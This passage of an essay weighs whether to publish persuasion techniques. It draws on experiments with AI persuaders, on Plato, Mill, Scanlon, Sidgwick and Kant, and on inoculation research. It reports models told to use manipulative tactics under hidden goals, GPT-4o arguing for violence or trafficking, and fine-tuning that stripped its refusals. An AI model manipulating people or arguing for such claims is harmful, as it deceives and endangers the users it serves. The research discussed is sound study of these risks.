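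Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were broadly accurate, but the later version of GPT-4o was less accurate when told to supply facts. Under that instruction, 62 per cent of its claims were broadly accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective settings would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

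Giving someone many true and relevant facts is hardly manipulation, since it offers them reasons. It comes closer to manipulation when many of the claims are false and arrive faster than the listener can check them. Withholding this technique from publication would protect nobody, because any debating coach already teaches beginners to have plenty of specific facts ready.

### Whether manipulative tactics add anything

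A manual of manipulation would presumably teach nastier tactics than presenting facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments that tested whether such tactics help. The experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investments and food supplements. Some participants read one-sided information cards. Others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. For half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt.

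In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained at least one of the tactics when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was not. Yet it was no better at changing people's opinions on policy or getting them to sign a petition. The tactics did help in some of the other experiments, where they strengthened existing leanings about investments in more people and led more people to switch from one supplement to another. Akbulut and colleagues concluded that how often a model manipulates does not consistently predict how often it succeeds.

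Results also differed by country, with Indian participants responding differently from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A tactic that works on one population may have little effect on another, which counts against the idea of a technique that works on nearly everyone. But the stakes were low, because the charities, funds and supplements were all invented and participants risked at most a small bonus. For ethical reasons, the researchers could not test whether the tactics would cost people their savings.

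Descriptions of such tactics are also easy to find. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) briefly defines 31 acceptable persuasion strategies and 11 coercive or distorting ones in a table adapted mostly from earlier work. The strategies that people and machines use can be mundane. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used a language model to label the strategies in a large set of persuasive conversations, and acknowledging the other person's point of view was among the most frequent. Personal questions appeared in only 8 per cent of the conversations and appeals to authority in 6 per cent. Its list of strategies came from conversations with AI persuaders, so it may miss methods that only humans favour.

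### Experts with the machine's own instructions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on whether a technique works for many different human persuaders and whether people can learn it from a description. In 18,978 typed conversations, AI models and several groups of people tried to persuade members of the British public, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table gives the results for ten policy questions.

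| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in attitude, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Notice of the questions a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
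| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to supply information | About 13 |

The debaters had an average of almost nine years of competitive experience, picked the questions themselves, and could win up to £1,000. Together, these advantages put them 3.6 points ahead of people with no preparation. Most readers of a published manual would have more in common with the unprepared group, so a technique that requires expertise would be much less effective when they used it. But the gap between experts and novices is modest, so a novice without a manual can already persuade people to some extent.

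The coaching came close to directly testing whether people can learn persuasion techniques from a description. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read the instructions it had been following, and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have said in their place at any point in those conversations. People could learn as much from few published articles. Afterwards the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the improvement may have been due to chance.

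In another condition, the researchers limited the AI to about the length and speed of a debater's messages, roughly 50 words after a minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words immediately. Its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This suggests that the AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could say in the time available, which someone typing by hand can't learn to match by reading a description.

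Two features of the experiment limit how far this applies to a published technique. The debaters were already very good, so they may have had less to learn than a beginner would. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-generated text, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed persuaders who would otherwise have pasted in prepared answers. A fraudster using a messaging app can paste in saved replies or text written by a chatbot.

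In a separate experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. The AI's instructions were to explain concretely what a donation achieves, which is again ordinary advice. The researchers caution that the results may differ for large or repeated donations.

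Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is compatible with no effect. They detected no lasting effect on donations. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Fading matters a great deal to a campaign that wants votes months later, but less to a fraudster, because the victim has to believe him only until the payment clears.

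Together, the experiments give a cautious author little reason to withhold a written account of how these systems persuade. Much of the effect seems to come from supplying many relevant claims, which is familiar advice, and reading an article does not give anyone the part that depends on speed or long training. The data may be riskier to publish. The second model, which picked the most promising replies, learned to do this from 56,283 conversations labelled with their results. Hackenburg and colleagues released the code and 24 sample conversations from their 2026 experiments but withheld the rest, partly because transcripts labelled in this way could help someone train a persuasive model.

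### Machines that will persuade on request

A manual is also less useful to a manipulator who can ask a chatbot to do the persuading. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which measures which models comply with such requests. The test covers 600 claims, from harmless matters of taste to conspiracy theories and incitement to murder, torture or human trafficking. A model is told to convince someone of one of these claims. GPT-4o plays that person, who starts out firmly opposed, and also judges whether each of the model's replies attempts to persuade. On a sample of replies, its judgements matched the majority view of three researchers 84 per cent of the time.

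All the models argued for the harmless claims. On the most harmful ones they differed sharply:

- OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet almost always refused to argue for violence, trafficking or torture.
- Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion in about 30 per cent of cases.
- GPT-4o did so for 59 of the 100 claims, although it refused every time when the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts.

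The last result suggests that some developers had trained their models to refuse to help with a crime, but not to refuse to talk someone else into committing one. The existing refusals were also easy to remove. Kowal and colleagues gave GPT-4o a small amount of extra training designed to get round its safeguards, and its refusal rate fell from between 9 and 39 per cent, depending on the subject, to 2 per cent or less.

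These results concern attempts, and nobody knows how many would have worked on a person. It would be indefensible to try to turn real people towards terrorism in an experiment, so a simulated listener is probably the best option researchers have. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and developers may have closed some of the gaps since. A model's refusals in one setting are a poor guide to its behaviour in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), which covers 13,590 scenarios including sales, bargaining and debate, found no stable tendency to manipulate in the models it examined. When manipulation meant that a model misrepresented what it would do, the behaviour depended mainly on the rewards on offer and how far the user seemed to permit it.

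Someone who cannot find a model that will argue for harmful claims may be able to train one. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) gave an openly available model extra training on about 1,000 factual arguments for harmless opinions. Without any instruction to persuade, the model then tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories 59 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent. On the most harmful claims, the rate rose from zero to 4 per cent. The training needed only a single graphics processor. The researchers used only one model, which is tiny by current standards at 7 billion parameters, and did not test whether anyone would find it convincing.

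A willing model affects the argument about publication mainly by raising *q*, the probability of harm if the author stays silent. A recruiter who can have a chatbot write to a hundred young men at once gains little from an article on how to write to them. But a chatbot that argues fluently for a cause may still lack a particular insight that the author is holding back. Whether a machine would discover that insight by itself is a separate question.

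### Faster tools, small effects and vulnerable people

A more pessimistic view is that persuasion tools may improve faster than people's defences against them, even if progress is gradual, defences improve too, and no machine becomes able to persuade everyone of everything. Propagandists used to learn slowly, from unreliable signs of whether a campaign had worked, while a system that talks to millions of people can measure which replies succeed and adjust at once. Some methods may also work only in a precise form on a particular kind of listener, and no human persuader has enough conversations to find that form.

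The experiments support parts of this. Choosing replies with a model trained on past conversations made openly available chatbots more persuasive, and brought one small enough to run on a laptop up to the level of a leading commercial model of the time. People's defences also look weak. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had lied to them. Separate evidence is needed on whether training can make people more resistant. There is less evidence so far that machines will find the perfect approach to each individual, since personalisation added little in 2025.

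Faster progress of this kind would weaken the third condition more than it would strengthen the case for withholding publication. The coached debaters had to learn the AI's method and then write their own messages. With a tool that read a live conversation and suggested the next reply, users would not have to learn the method, so a description that an unskilled reader cannot use today could become useful once he can give it to such a tool. But a published article would add little to a tool that learns mostly from millions of conversations.

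Even a small effect can matter if enough people encounter it. Akbulut and colleagues make this point about harms that are slight for each individual, and Kowal and colleagues about attempts that usually fail. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fraudulent message deceives 1 in 1,000 recipients, and a better method raises this to 1.2 in 1,000. An experiment with a few thousand participants would probably miss the difference, but across ten million messages it would mean 2,000 more victims.

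Getting people to engage is often the harder part, however. The AI's conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were paid to take part. Few people would spend that long on an unsolicited message about rail ownership. Fraud and recruitment are exceptions, because the manipulator can offer something the target wants, such as money or companionship, and may be willing to spend weeks on one person.

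Average effects can also conceal a serious risk to a minority, as they do with news reports of suicide. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among the better informed. Even the less informed participants were adults who had chosen to join an online study and could follow a typed debate. Fraudsters look for more vulnerable people, such as a recently widowed man who is lonely and becoming forgetful. A method that barely moves the average participant might work well on him, but researchers could not ethically test this by trying to take his money.

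## Whether it is wrong to withhold an argument

Even if an author knew exactly how many people her technique would help fraudsters cheat, she would still have to decide whether publishing it was right. Her article harms nobody until a reader chooses to misuse it, and on one very old view only that reader is to blame. A later tradition holds that withholding an argument from people can wrong them even when it spares them harm.

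### The teacher of rhetoric

In Plato's *Gorgias*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates questions a famous teacher of rhetoric, the art of persuasive speaking. Gorgias says that he has often persuaded his brother's patients to accept medicine or surgery after his brother, a doctor, had failed. He claims that if a speaker and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of city physician, the speaker would win. Then he defends people who teach this power:

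1. Rhetoric, like boxing, has a rightful use, and the teacher passes it on for that use.
2. A pupil who learns to box and then beats his father has turned the skill to the opposite use.
3. The blame for misuse falls on the person who misuses the skill.
4. A city should therefore punish the pupil and leave the teacher alone.

As Rachel Barney notes, the speech sounds like a reply to an objection, although nobody in the dialogue has raised one.

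Socrates asks whether Gorgias also teaches his pupils what is just, and Gorgias says he would teach it to anyone who did not know. Socrates argues that learning justice makes a person just, as learning building makes a person a builder, and that a just person never wants to do wrong. It follows that no pupil of Gorgias could misuse rhetoric, although Gorgias said earlier that a teacher is not to blame if one does. The comparison with building is the weak step, because plenty of people know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway.

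Gorgias could admit that he does not make his pupils just, but his excuse would still be incomplete. The pupil's guilt does not clear the teacher, just as a violent husband's guilt does not clear the shopkeeper who heard his threats and sold him a knife. A boxing teacher also knows his pupils and can turn away the dangerous ones, whereas an author writes for strangers and can only estimate how they will use what she publishes.

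Aristotle gave a fuller defence at the start of his *Rhetoric*. He thought that true and just claims naturally tend to win, so when they lose, the people who argued for them are at fault. Some audiences cannot follow expert instruction, so speakers must start from what those audiences already believe. Speakers should also be able to argue both sides of a question, because this helps them see the facts and answer opponents who argue unfairly, but they must not use this ability to make people believe what is wrong.

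Aristotle considered the objection that an unjust speaker can do great harm. He replied that strength, health, wealth, military command and every other good thing except virtue can also do great harm when used unjustly. He still objected to some ways of persuading. He wrote that moving a judge to anger or pity is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it, and he praised courts that forbade speakers to stray from the facts.

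Suppose a psychologist works out how to make people with early dementia believe that they have already agreed to a payment. This technique has no honest use. Gorgias's excuse therefore fails, because a teacher could not intend it to be used rightly. Aristotle's comparison also fails, because strength and wealth are good things that some people misuse. Aristotle's point about answering unfair argument still holds, since relatives and bank staff may need to recognise the trick. But recognising a trick usually takes less detail than performing it, just as a doctor must know the signs of a poisoning but not how to prepare the poison. We would need experiments to find out how well recognising the trick protects people.

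Few persuasion techniques are so one-sided. Charities use vivid stories and deadlines as much as swindlers do, and Aristotle's reply is a good one for techniques like these.

### Mill on dangerous opinions

The best-known case for letting dangerous opinions circulate is in the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), "Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion." Mill writes that silencing an opinion robs everyone, including later generations, and robs those who reject the opinion even more than those who hold it. If the opinion is right, they lose the chance to exchange error for truth. If it is wrong, they lose the clearer understanding of the truth that comes from seeing it collide with error. He adds that a mistaken opinion may contain part of the truth, and that people who never hear their beliefs challenged hold them as prejudices.

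Mill argued that the usefulness of an opinion is itself a matter of opinion, and needs discussion as much as the opinion itself. This applies to an author who says she is withholding an argument because it is harmful, whether or not it is true. If she also hides her reasons for thinking it dangerous, nobody can tell her that she is mistaken. Yudkowsky's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk had this effect on LessWrong, where critics could not explain why they thought the danger was imaginary.

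*Session 21*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, identifies two limits of Mill's defence of free expression. First, the defence rests partly on the empirical claims that free discussion favours the truth and that the truth makes people better off, which may not always hold. Second, it appeals to the value of true beliefs, which a sufficiently serious danger could outweigh.

Mill's argument applies better to opinions than to techniques. The claim that a method deceives one person in five is an opinion that other researchers could test and correct. The method itself is neither true nor false, so nobody exchanges error for truth by learning to use it.

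Mill allowed an exception to his defence of free speech when the circumstances make an opinion "a positive instigation to some mischievous act". A newspaper may print that corn-dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who says so to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house. The opinion is the same in both cases, but a newspaper reader has time to think and to hear a reply before acting.

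The example gives an author a reason to time publication carefully, but not to stay silent permanently. An economist who discovers what kind of rumour can cause a bank run might publish in a quiet year but wait if customers are already queuing to withdraw their money. Very few journal articles resemble a speech to a mob, though a post on a forum whose members are planning an attack comes much closer.

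### Scanlon on reasons and means

T. M. Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972) tries to protect speech without relying on Mill's claims about the benefits of discussion. His "Millian Principle" holds that two kinds of harm can never justify legal restrictions on expression, even if they would not have happened without that expression. The first is the harm people suffer by coming to hold false beliefs because of what they heard. The second is the harm people do after hearing something that contributed to their act only by convincing them it was worth doing.

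His argument starts from what makes a government legitimate:

1. A government is legitimate only if citizens can accept its authority while still seeing themselves as equal, autonomous and rational.
2. Autonomous people decide for themselves what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting.
3. They could not do this if they allowed the government to keep arguments from them in case they drew the wrong conclusions.
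4. A legitimate government therefore cannot restrict expression on that ground.

Giving people the means to cause harm is different from persuading them to cause it. Scanlon imagines an inventor who finds a simple way to make nerve gas at home, and thinks the state may stop the inventor from handing out the recipe, just as it may stop him from handing out the gas. The recipe helps people do something they already wanted to do, whereas an argument for gassing one's neighbours would have to convince them first.

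The line between giving someone a reason to act and helping them do it is not always clear. In an example from the MIT notes, someone tells a robber that a particular bank has poor security, which is both a reason to rob that bank and a help in robbing it.

Publishing a persuasion technique affects both the readers who learn it and the people they use it on, and both effects matter. If a reader already wants to cheat someone, the article gives them the means. But if the "technique" is just a good argument, the target is harmed only by being convinced, and it would be odd if the state could forbid teaching an argument that it could not forbid people to make.

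Suppose an economist shows that a bank cannot pay its debts. Depositors read her article and withdraw their money, and the bank collapses within a day. The collapse happens because people saw a good reason to act and acted on it, so under Scanlon's principle the collapse cannot justify suppressing the article. If the economist keeps quiet to save the bank, she leaves depositors to risk their savings without knowing a fact that most of them would want to know.

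Suppose a pamphlet describes the bank's losses accurately but leaves out that the government insures every deposit. Its readers form a false belief and act on it. Under Scanlon's principle, neither the false belief nor the harm that results from acting on it can justify restricting the pamphlet, even if the writer misled people deliberately. Many of Scanlon's readers find this too permissive. Scanlon came to agree, and in a 1979 article he conceded that the principle was hard to reconcile with laws against deceptive advertising. An honest author has an easier choice than a legislator, because she can add the missing fact and publish.

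A third case is a telephone script in which the caller tells a customer that thieves are emptying her account and she has two minutes to move her savings. The script literally gives her a reason to act, since she believes her money is in danger. But it works by leaving her no time to check. Scanlon meant his principle to allow restrictions on expression that causes panic, such as a shout of "fire" in a crowded theatre. One question in the MIT notes is how it can, since the shout also convinces people that running is worthwhile. The best answer relies on his premise about autonomy. People cannot weigh reasons in two minutes of terror, so stopping the caller does not deprive them of a decision. Publishing the script would give fraudsters the means to steal, and the harm to their victims would not come from the kind of persuasion that Scanlon wanted to protect.

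### When an author stays silent

Mill and Scanlon were concerned with people who stop someone else from speaking. An author who decides not to publish her own article stops nobody, and another researcher can still discover and publish the same thing. Scanlon's argument gives readers no grounds to complain about her decision, because it rests on the limits of a state's authority over its citizens, not on an individual right to information.

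Mill's argument still has some force, since readers lose a truth, or a useful error, no matter who withholds it. The loss is usually smaller when one author stays silent than when a law silences everyone who had the same idea. Legal freedom to publish also does not make publishing wise. *Freedom of Expression and the Liberalism of Fear* draws on Mill's pessimism about human nature to argue that the law should tolerate much false, demeaning and even hateful speech. It accepts that toleration has substantial moral drawbacks and argues for addressing them without legal restrictions. Self-restraint by authors is one way to do that.

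Whether withholding an argument wrongs anyone depends on what the author owes them. A doctor owes a patient her diagnosis, but a philosopher has no such duty to share a bleak, unfinished essay. A researcher who learns that fraudsters are already using her method owes its likely victims some warning, even if she withholds the details. Publishing only part of an argument can be worse than publishing nothing. Someone who argues for a conclusion while hiding the strongest objection she knows misleads her readers, even if every sentence is true.

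A common objection to withholding an argument is that it is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides or bypasses people's choices for their own good. The objection applies when an author keeps a sound argument from competent adults because she thinks it would make them unhappy or lead them to a bad decision. She uses no force, but she makes the same judgement about them that Scanlon said the state may not make. She can often avoid the objection by letting readers decide, for instance by putting the argument behind a clear warning. Scanlon also allowed people to agree to be protected from some information, if their consent was real.

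The charge of paternalism does not fit an author who withholds a fraudster's method to protect third parties. She isn't shielding the fraudster from his own choices, and his victims never chose to have the method used on them. Paternalism is therefore a serious objection to withholding unwelcome arguments, but a weak one to withholding techniques that mostly hurt other people.

### Sidgwick's secret morality

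Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, went much further in defending secrecy. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he reasoned that if the right act is the one with the best consequences, then recommending or teaching an act must also be judged by its own consequences. So it may be right to do something in private that it would be wrong to advocate openly, or to teach one group of people what it would be wrong to teach another.

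Sidgwick saw that his conclusion, that secrecy can sometimes make an otherwise wrong act right, might itself do harm if many people believed it. He thought there were strong utilitarian reasons to uphold the ordinary view that it cannot, so he concluded that the doctrine of secret, or "esoteric", morality should itself stay esoteric. He added that a utilitarian might even hope that most people would keep away from utilitarianism, since its vague and complicated calculations could lead to bad results in their hands. In Bostrom's terms, Sidgwick treated his own moral theory as an information hazard, although he published it in a book that is still in print.

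In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, De Lazari-Radek and Singer revive Sidgwick's position. They argue that consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their consequences, seems to imply that secrecy can sometimes determine whether an act is right or wrong. Voiron and Puumala (2025) discuss a similar modern problem. If one person's emissions make no difference to the climate, consequentialism does not condemn those emissions, but a campaigner who accepted this conclusion might reasonably hesitate to publicize it.

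The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that Singer practises esoteric morality himself. Singer's principles seem to require the rich to give far more to charity than he now asks of them in public, and in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited* Caplan calls the difference a "noble lie" meant to avoid putting people off. But a person can ask for less than they think ideal without lying, as long as they don't say that the smaller amount is all morality demands. Similarly, an author who withholds a dangerous argument is not lying unless she tells readers that no such argument exists.

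Sidgwick's reasoning is the most general support for withholding, because it separates the truth of an argument from the value of publishing it. It applies to both sound arguments and fraudsters' scripts, and it doesn't protect readers who would object to having an argument withheld from them. The decision depends entirely on the author's estimate of the consequences, which may be poor.

### Kant's publicity test and Williams's criticism

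In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for actions that affect other people's rights. Such an action is wrong if openly declaring the principle behind it would defeat its purpose or provoke everyone's resistance. A ruler who plans to break a treaty as soon as it suits him fails the test, because nobody would sign a treaty with him if he said so. Passing the test does not show that an action is right, since a ruler strong enough to ignore resistance can announce whatever he likes.

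Whether an author passes the test depends on her principle. She could easily announce "I do not publish methods whose main use is to cheat people" and still follow it, because readers would still not know the methods and most would approve. If she announced "I hide sound arguments from my readers when I think they would draw conclusions I dislike," readers would stop trusting her account of any question on which she had a view, and her silence would no longer influence them.

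Kant thought people could be honest without saying everything they believe. In 1766 he wrote to the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn that he was convinced of many things he would never have the courage to say, but that he would never say anything he did not believe. To pass the publicity test, an author must be able to declare her principle, but she can still leave a great deal unsaid.

Bernard Williams attacked Sidgwick's position as "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. He meant an arrangement in which a small elite knows the real justification for the rules, while everyone else follows them for reasons the elite considers useful but does not share. *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2013), the Polish version of their article, begins with the passage that is open to this criticism, in which Sidgwick divides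 society into enlightened utilitarians, who can live by refined rules with exceptions, and everyone else.

The complaint is partly that such an elite treats other adults as people to manage. An expert who keeps a sound argument from the public because they would misunderstand it can be criticized for the same reason, even if she means well. But someone who declines to publish a method of fraud does not have to think she is wiser than her readers, since most of them could understand and agree with her reason.

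Defenders of Sidgwick can reply that a theory may be true even if its consequences are unattractive, and that consequentialism usually favours openness. In *Publicity in morality*, a reply to De Lazari-Radek and Singer, the philosopher Brad Hooker acknowledges that they accept strong consequentialist reasons for transparency in most circumstances. The two sides disagree about the remaining cases. If a moral justification must be one that the people affected could know and accept, an author may not rely on reasons she would have to conceal from her readers. Otherwise, secrecy about her reasons should be judged by its results, like any other act.

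### Publishing the rule but not the content

An author can meet much of the objection from Kant and Williams by publishing her rule for withholding but not the dangerous content. She might say that she leaves out the working details of any method that serves mainly to take money from confused or frightened people, and explain why. Readers then know what policy they are subject to and can dispute it. For example, the World Health Organization's advice on reporting suicide openly tells journalists to omit the method and gives its reasons.

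The compromise works better for techniques than for arguments. Readers can accept a rule against printing working scripts for fraud without seeing any of the scripts. But under a rule against printing "arguments that people would find too convincing", they would have to give up their own judgement on questions they cannot identify, and they could not tell whether the rule protects them or only the author's opinions.

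Even with a good public rule, readers cannot check how the author applied it in a particular case. She could let them check more by announcing each omission and describing it in general terms. But a fraudster would then learn that a method exists and roughly where to look, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense. If she publishes only the general rule, she reveals less, but readers must trust that she hasn't stretched it to cover a result that embarrasses her. Sidgwick would add that making a rule public also has consequences, and that in some cases the best policy might be an unannounced one. Kant's test rules out an unannounced policy if it affects other people's rights and would fail if disclosed.

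### The damage to norms of truthfulness

Bostrom considers the danger to truthful reporting perhaps the strongest reason for openness. It is an example of what he calls a norm hazard. Some social norms work only because people expect one another to follow them, and information that upsets those expectations can leave everyone worse off. In a society with little corruption, for example, honest people tend to do well. If they come to believe that most others take bribes, honesty starts to look foolish, and more people take bribes until the belief becomes true.

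The norm of reporting what one has found could break down in a similar way. A researcher who publishes an awkward result suffers for it, and she is more willing to publish if she expects her colleagues to do the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that withholding one technique would prevent 20 frauds, but that 1,000 colleagues with awkward results of their own would each become 1 percentage point more likely to follow the example and bury their result as possibly dangerous. On average, ten more results would go unreported. An author who thinks only about her own article would leave them out of *C*, the drawbacks of secrecy.

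The argument is awkward for people who use it to defend openness. If knowing that researchers sometimes withhold things weakens the norm, then a researcher who makes a justified exception has a reason to keep quiet about it. This would be a form of Sidgwick's secret morality, adopted to protect truthfulness, and it conflicts with the proposal to publish the rule. Keeping quiet is also risky, because colleagues who later discovered the exception would probably lose more trust in her than if she had announced it at the start.

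The damage an exception does must depend partly on how clear its limits are. Researchers already conceal the names of patients and anonymous reviewers, and this does not seem to have made them less truthful about their findings. These exceptions are known to everyone and are hard to use for hiding an inconvenient result. A narrow exception for working instructions whose main use is to cheat people could be similar. An exception for "harmful ideas" would be much easier to abuse, because almost anyone can find some harm in an idea they dislike. Bostrom offers no measure of how fragile the norms of truth-seeking are, so an author has to guess how much weight to give the risk of damaging them.

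## Whether knowing a technique protects against it

The main reason to publish a persuasion technique is that people who know about it may be able to resist it. This resistance makes up most of *B*, the benefits of publishing, in the third premise. The invented figures for the psychologist's article were based on the assumption that readers would resist, but a real article would protect a reader only if she recognised the technique while someone was using it on her, believed it could work on her, and changed what she did.

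### The Institute for Propaganda Analysis

In 1937 Clyde Miller, who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College, founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis with money from the department-store owner Edward Filene. Many Americans believed that propaganda had helped draw their country into the First World War, and they were now hearing fascist and communist appeals. The institute aimed to protect the public by explaining how propaganda works. Its bulletin listed seven devices: name-calling, glittering generalities, transfer, testimonial, plain folks, card stacking and band wagon. In name-calling, for example, a propagandist attaches a bad label to an idea so that people reject it without looking at the evidence. Schools used the list, and in 1939 the institute published a book that applied it to the speeches of Father Coughlin, a radio priest with a huge audience.

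Critics complained that this teaching made pupils cynical. A pupil who had learned the seven devices could find them in almost any speech, because honest campaigners also quote people their listeners admire and appeal to shared values. The list helped her see how a speaker was trying to persuade her, but not whether he was right. The institute closed in 1942, soon after the United States entered the Second World War, when it had become hard to keep analyzing propaganda from every side dispassionately.

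### McGuire's inoculation theory

In the early 1960s the social psychologist William McGuire offered an account of how people come to resist persuasion. He studied beliefs that his participants had hardly ever heard anyone dispute, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Such beliefs turned out to be easy to shake, much as Mill would have expected. McGuire compared their holders to someone who has grown up in a germ-free environment, and proposed a kind of vaccination, now called psychological inoculation:

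1. The person learns that someone may attack her belief. This threat gives her a motive to prepare.
2. She meets a weakened version of the attack, too feeble to change her mind.
3. She reads or works out a refutation of it.
4. When a stronger attack comes later, she has both the motive to resist and some practice in answering.

In McGuire's experiments, people who had read refutations of a few objections to their belief better resisted a later attack on it than people who had read only arguments in its favour. They also gained some protection against objections they had not seen refuted.

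In theory, inoculation can protect a false belief as well as a true one, so making people resistant to persuasion helps them only when they should resist it. A cult leader, for example, can inoculate his followers against their worried relatives by telling them what the relatives will say and how to rebut it.

### Videos that explain manipulation techniques

McGuire protected specific beliefs against specific arguments. A newer approach teaches people to recognise techniques, hoping that one lesson will also protect them against new messages. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five animated videos, each about a minute and a half long. Each video warned viewers that someone might try to mislead them, explained what was wrong with a technique, and gave a harmless example of it.

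The researchers ran six controlled experiments with 6,464 Americans. Participants watched one of the videos or an unrelated control clip about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post appeared at random in a manipulative or neutral version. The table shows how much better each video's viewers were than the control group at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones, in standard deviations. A figure of 0.5 means half the typical spread between individuals.

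| Technique explained | Recognising the technique | Judging which posts to trust | Deciding which posts to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally manipulative language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.11 (could be chance) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

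The sixth experiment tested the first video again a year later, and the gains were somewhat larger. But for every video, viewers improved much more at recognising the technique than at deciding what to trust or share. Someone can learn what a false dichotomy is and still share one because she agrees with it. The experiments also recorded only what people said they would share.

The researchers ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube to see whether they would work outside the laboratory. About 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of them saw a headline and had to say which technique it used, if any. Similar users who had not seen a video answered the same question, bringing the total to 22,632 responses. The videos improved recognition by about 5 per cent on average. On the scale the researchers used, the effect was 0.09, just below the 0.10 they had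 set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

Every headline in the YouTube test used one of the techniques, so a viewer who had begun to see emotional language everywhere would also have scored well. Viewers took the test a median of 18 hours after the video, so the results don't show how long the lesson lasts.

At about five cents a view, the campaign would have cost roughly $48,000 for those 967,000 people. That is cheap, but an author who publishes an article does not pay for such a campaign, and without something like it few potential victims would hear of her findings. The videos used only fictitious and humorous examples, including a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*, so whatever protection they gave did not depend on showing anyone a message that a manipulator could use.

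### Discernment and general distrust

The old complaint about cynicism is now a question about how to measure the effect of a lesson on manipulation. Suppose a woman sees 100 true posts and 100 false ones, and at first believes 70 of the true and 40 of the false. The table uses invented figures to show two ways the lesson might change how many of each she believes.

| | True posts believed | False posts believed | Correct judgements out of 200 |
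|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 70 | 40 | 130 |
| After, if she is only more suspicious | 55 | 25 | 130 |
| After, if she is more discerning | 70 | 25 | 145 |

If a participant learns about a technique and then believes 25 false posts instead of 40, she may have become better at telling true posts from false ones, or only more suspicious of all posts. If she is only more suspicious, she has also stopped believing 15 true posts and is right no more often than before. A researcher who asked only about false posts would see the same improvement either way, so an experiment can measure discernment, the ability to tell true from false, only if participants judge both kinds of post.

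*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) applied this distinction to five earlier papers on two popular online games. In *Bad News*, the player acts as a fake-news producer for about 15 minutes, gathering followers with tactics such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19. Some of the five papers had omitted the ratings of true news from their main analysis or had not reported them at all.

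The reanalysis estimated how often a player would rate a random true item above a random false one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In the largest sample, 13,564 people who played *Bad News*, the figure rose from 88 to 91 per cent, which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham considered almost negligible. The general tendency to rate items as false rose considerably more. In most of the smaller experiments, players became more suspicious but not significantly better at telling true items from false ones. In one experiment, people who had played *Go Viral!* were better at this a week later, but so were people who had played *Tetris*.

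*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) then reported on four student teams in Canada that repeated one of the *Bad News* experiments with more true posts. Among the 180 participants who played the game, belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true posts by 0.51. The combined data did not show that players got better at telling true posts from false ones. However, three-quarters of the posts were false, so some extra suspicion may have been reasonable.

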